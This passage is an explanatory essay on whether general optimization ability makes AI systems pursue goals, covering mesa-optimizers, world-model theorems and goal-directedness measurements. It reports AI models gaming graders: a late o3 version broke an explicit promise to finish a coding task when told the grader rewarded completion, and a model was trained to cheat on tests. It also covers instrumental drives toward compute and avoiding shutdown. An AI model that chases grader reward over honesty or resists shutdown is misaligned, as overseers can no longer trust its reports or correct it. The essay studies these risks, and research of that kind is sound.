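So no average score can establish generality for every possible mixture of tasks, but some guarantees do hold for every mixture. Levin search is within a fixed factor of any given rival on each problem, so it is also within that factor on average, whatever the mixture. Majumdar's theorem is about reaching a fixed standard, while performance universality is about keeping up with rivals.

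Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make a general system stop being general. The proof doesn't establish this, because it replaces a share of the tasks with one that the system fails, and that share has to exceed the permitted failure rate. If a system may fail on 5% of tasks and currently fails on 1%, slightly more than 4% of the tasks would have to be replaced before it exceeded the limit.

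## Does being able to optimize anything make a system pursue goals?

A dispatcher could use a general optimizer for routes today and timetables tomorrow, and decide each time what counts as a good answer. Many researchers worry that a sufficiently general AI system would instead have aims of its own. It would be a *general goal-pursuer*, a system that steers towards the same outcomes across many kinds of situation, by whatever means work there. The argument from general ability to goal pursuit has four steps:

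1. Training on varied tasks favours systems that search for a good plan, because no system can store a ready-made response to every situation.
2. A general-purpose search can work towards any goal.
3. A system that contains such a search will therefore have goals, and will pursue them in new situations too.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off, so the system will try to secure these as well.

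*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) makes the best-known case for learned search. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) extended that case to search that accepts any goal. The point about money and computers as intermediate goals goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) calls such goals a key ingredient in many accounts of how AI could cause harm.

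Hubinger and colleagues define "optimizer" more strictly than usual, as a system that internally searches through options and compares them by an objective it also represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer in this sense, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a learning algorithm searches for good settings for a neural network, and the resulting network may or may not do any searching. If the network does search in this way, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, and its internal objective may differ from the one its programmers used in training.

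### Does varied training favour search?

Training can tune a network's responses to particular situations, or it can build a search that works out a response on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model. They measure improvement in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. A search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits to build. Training divides the remaining bits among the situations, so each one gets

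(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², a cost chosen only for illustration.

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each, by tuning alone | Best value of x | Bits for each, with the best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search hardly matters with ten kinds of situation, but with a thousand, the system relies on it entirely. However, the model assumes, as Goldfeder and colleagues do in their case for specialized AI, that nothing learned for one task helps with another. If one habit, such as braking when something blocks the road, is useful in 900 of the 1,000 situations, training has to tune it only once. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model contains many questionable simplifications.

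They also argue that favouring short programs in training might produce a system that can solve every maze, even if it practised on only one. A system can get through a long maze by storing every turn or by storing a method for finding paths. If the maze is long enough, the method is shorter than the list of turns.

Search also works by dividing problems into smaller ones, as johnswentworth points out. A program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento. If it accepts any start and destination, it can use the same code to plan both routes, which takes less space than a separate planner for each. Rules of thumb can also be reused, because they tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar should start by finding a free hour, whether the plan is to buy groceries, see a film or hold a meeting.

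In a comment on the essay, Ivan Vendrov objects that standard training favours networks whose settings are numerically small, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. He adds that models like GPT-3 could shrink only by about half before their performance collapsed, so most of their settings seemed to be necessary. But he also says the essay made him think learned search was more likely, because of its examples of general methods for finding rules of thumb.

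Speed is a more serious obstacle. A system that searches has to do so for every answer, whereas a stored response is available immediately. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour search if it penalizes long programs and to discourage it if it penalizes slow ones. Training also usually changes a network in small steps, each of which has to improve its results, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve them. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers lack a clear idea of what "search" covers and of which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn.

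The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle this in either direction, because the tasks people use for training don't form a class closed under permutation.

Levin's theorem also leaves open whether training produces general search. Levin search is a short program that finds an answer to any solvable problem with a verifier, so compact general search exists. But training doesn't try programs in order of length and running time, and a network that ran Levin search internally would be far too slow to score well. Only experiments can establish which algorithms training finds.

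### Accepting a goal and having one

A SAT solver is an extreme example of general search without goal pursuit. It accepts any Boolean formula, and every problem in NP can be translated into one, so one customer can use it to plan a timetable and another to check the design of a computer chip. It does not steer towards any one outcome across these jobs. It returns an answer and stops, and it does nothing to bring about more satisfiable formulas or to make anybody act on its answers.

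The reverse also exists. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C through heatwaves and cold snaps, but it cannot optimize anything else.

A company could still use a SAT solver to build a system that pursues a goal. Suppose a program checks a warehouse's stock every hour, translates "no shelf runs empty this week" into a formula, and sends the solver's answer to suppliers as orders. The whole system will adjust its orders to keep the shelves full through strikes, floods and sudden demand. The solver is unchanged, but the program now gives it the same objective every hour, along with current information about the warehouse, and acts on its answers.

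This example also shows when Omohundro and Bostrom's point applies. Search often produces intermediate goals, such as reaching Sacramento on the way to Seattle, but only from among the options it considers. A SAT solver would run faster with more memory, but it can't choose to buy any because its only options are settings of variables. A planner that can place orders might find that buying a second computer helps to keep the shelves full, but only if it plans far enough ahead for the purchase to pay off.

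A trained network is harder to judge than the warehouse system because nobody writes down its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, but not in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. There, an agent that has learned to look for red things will use its skill at solving mazes to reach the furniture.

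In that example, every maze has the same goal, so training can build the goal into the network. If each task instead comes with different instructions, training favours a search that takes its goal from them. Being able to work towards any goal is then a reason to doubt that the search has a fixed one. johnswentworth suggests that researchers could use this ability for safety by finding where a network stores the search's current goal and replacing it. But some part of the system still has to supply the goals, and that part might have learned lasting preferences.

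People are the clearest example of a system with both general search and lasting goals. johnswentworth describes a man called Benito, whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad and setting moderation policies for the online forum LessWrong. Benito presumably also has private aims. But evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and having children over whole lifetimes, so the human case can't show that general search produces lasting goals by itself. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a searching system will have coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

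### When a search finds another searcher

Even if a search has no goals, it might return a program that has them. Hubinger and colleagues consider a learning algorithm that looks for the shortest program that solves a task, and think it plausible that this program would itself be an optimizer. The learning algorithm would have checked only the program's results in training, so the program's goal could differ from the task. For example, if the task is to find doors and every door in training is red, a program that looks for red things would pass every test.

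How much this matters depends on what the user asks for. If Levin search factors 8,633, the result is a pair of numbers that the user can check with one multiplication. Whatever objective the program that printed them had doesn't matter, provided the program could do nothing except print. If the user asks for a program to control a robot, and the verifier tests it in a thousand mazes, the user will then run it in places the tests didn't cover. Hutter's algorithm avoids relying on tests by accepting only programs with a proof that they are right on every input, but that requires an exact specification of the right answer, which nobody has for most of what a robot does.

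Penalizing computation might help, because it pushes the learning algorithm to work out rules of thumb in advance instead of producing a program that searches. Hubinger and colleagues therefore speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Levin search penalizes running time, but only mildly, since doubling a program's running time lowers its priority no more than adding one bit to its code.

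### What a general agent has to know

A SAT solver needs no knowledge of warehouses, because the user puts all the relevant facts into the formula. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that has to reach many different goals in the same environment must have learned how that environment works.

They consider an environment with finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. An action leads from one state to the next with some fixed probability P. The agent receives a goal, which may consist of up to n subgoals in order, such as finding an engineer and then raising the alarm. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.5, for example, it succeeds at least half as often on every goal. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for various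 goals can then work out each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P and δ are both 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals and at most 0.01 for one that can handle 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate knowledge if it can handle very long sequences.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. The agent's first action commits it to trying to make the door open either more than 30 times in 100 attempts or at most 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so its choice shows roughly whether the door opens more than 30% of the time. Repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows down the probability that the door opens.

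The theorem has an exception for agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can perform perfectly without encoding any of these probabilities, and we cannot infer anything about them from its choices.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents broke the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely on some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The original proof requires the agent to see the whole state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

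This result strongly supports the idea that general ability can serve any goal, since accurate knowledge of an environment is useful whatever one wants to do there. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a general agent will have goals, because every agent in the theorem receives its goal from outside, and the theorem doesn't cover what an agent would do without one. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the agent's choices encode the knowledge, not that the agent uses it to plan.

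### How steadily do language models work towards a goal?

Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities for a goal that a user has set. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result).

In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a typical error of 10%. Suppose a random pair of blocks reaches 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 17 cm if it measured as well as it does when measuring is its only job. If it actually reaches 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over a random choice, so its score is 0.75. A less skilled model can still get a full score by doing its best, so the score separates effort from skill.

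The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In other tasks, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random extracts from Wikipedia interrupted them and a fifth of their actions went wrong. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

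These models are far behind those of December 2026, so their scores are out of date. The distinction between ability and effort still matters, because a model can have an ability without reliably using it for its task. But a high score would show only that a model works hard for its user, not that it has aims of its own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent keeps to its goal when the surroundings change. The agent coped well with changes that didn't make the task harder, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. However, irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

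Failures provide another kind of evidence. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) therefore divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 km. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have a mean squared error of 100, but only the first makes the same error every time. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so the first model scores 0% and the second 100%.

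The paper tests Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's idea that more intelligent entities are harder to describe in terms of a single goal. In its synthetic environment, variance accounts for nearly all the error once models are large enough. If real systems follow this pattern, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

But error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a larger model reduces bias² from 100 to 1 and variance from 100 to 9. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although its total error has fallen by 95% and its answers vary much less. A high share is evidence that the remaining mistakes have no common direction, but it doesn't show that the system has become less able to work towards a goal.

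### Is reward the goal?

Many AI systems learn by *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that earns high scores more likely. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", that a system trained this way need not have a high score as its goal.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that has learned to grab trash whenever it recognizes some in the middle of its view. Rewards may have strengthened this habit, but reward is not part of the habit itself. The robot might therefore ignore a button that let it get a high score without grabbing any trash.

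*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how training can strengthen a habit that has no effect on the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with a compliment, and these earn an average reward of 0.6, while the others earn 0.4 because they happen to be less thorough. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share with compliments rises to 60%. In the paper's simulation, which used 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones, even though the reward didn't depend on the traits.

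Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that reward is the goal. Some systems may still learn to aim at it, since thinking about the grader is itself a habit that can earn high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment to test whether they do. This is hard to test because a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

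The researchers therefore made two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour follows the grader's preference as described in its documents. The researchers used training documents rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test.

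They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The gap is a better measure than either figure alone because both sets of documents contain a lot about honesty, which probably made the models more honest in general.

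The researchers found a similar trend on morally unimportant matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier versions did. Their behavior changed little across versions when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average effect of the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

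A late version of o3 adjusted its behaviour to the same target in tasks as different as keeping a promise and choosing a coding style, which is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like a general goal-pursuer. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has in certain kinds of situation. A model may consider the grader in coding tasks, for example, but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, though the two could behave very differently when nobody is grading them.

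*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One failed replication with a different model casts little doubt on the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

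The variety of the training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which a system can succeed at a task either by using skills specific to that task or by working out what the grader will reward. With a thousand kinds of task, the system practices each specific skill on only one of them, but it can practice thinking about the grader on all of them. In the model, the habit of thinking about the grader can therefore come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are varied enough.

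This conclusion assumes that thinking about the grader improves results on average, and that the habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as specific skills do. One commenter objects that motives tied to a particular context may make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. Another points out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but has nothing to do with reward. So varied training can favour general skills without favouring general goals.

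A more developed theory followed on 3 December 2026 in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Teun van der Weij and colleagues quantify the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and report that they verified their framework on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. That hypothesis is close to the first step of the argument for general goal-pursuers, but differs in that varied training would favour a widely useful target, whether or not the system reaches it by searching through plans.

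### Separate services

If varied training causes the problem, developers could avoid it by building many narrow systems instead of one general one. Eric Drexler proposed that AI could develop as a collection of services, such as translation, route planning and chip design, which together would do everything a general system could. Each service would finish its task and stop, as a SAT solver does. Hubinger and colleagues mention that this approach might make mesa-optimizers less likely and still compete with general systems.

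The idea is a strong objection to the claim that broad capability *requires* a single agent with lasting goals, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what developers will build. In the experiments with *optimize_anything*, a system got better results when it worked on related problems together, so developers who keep every service separate give up some performance.

Developers can also sell one broadly trained model as many services, each with its own instructions and a limited task. This restricts what the model can do in any one job, but it doesn't undo the effects of training. The late version of o3 had only one coding task when it didn't do what it had said it would, and it was still sensitive to the grader because of its earlier training. To get the full benefit of Drexler's proposal, developers would have to train the services separately as well as use them separately.
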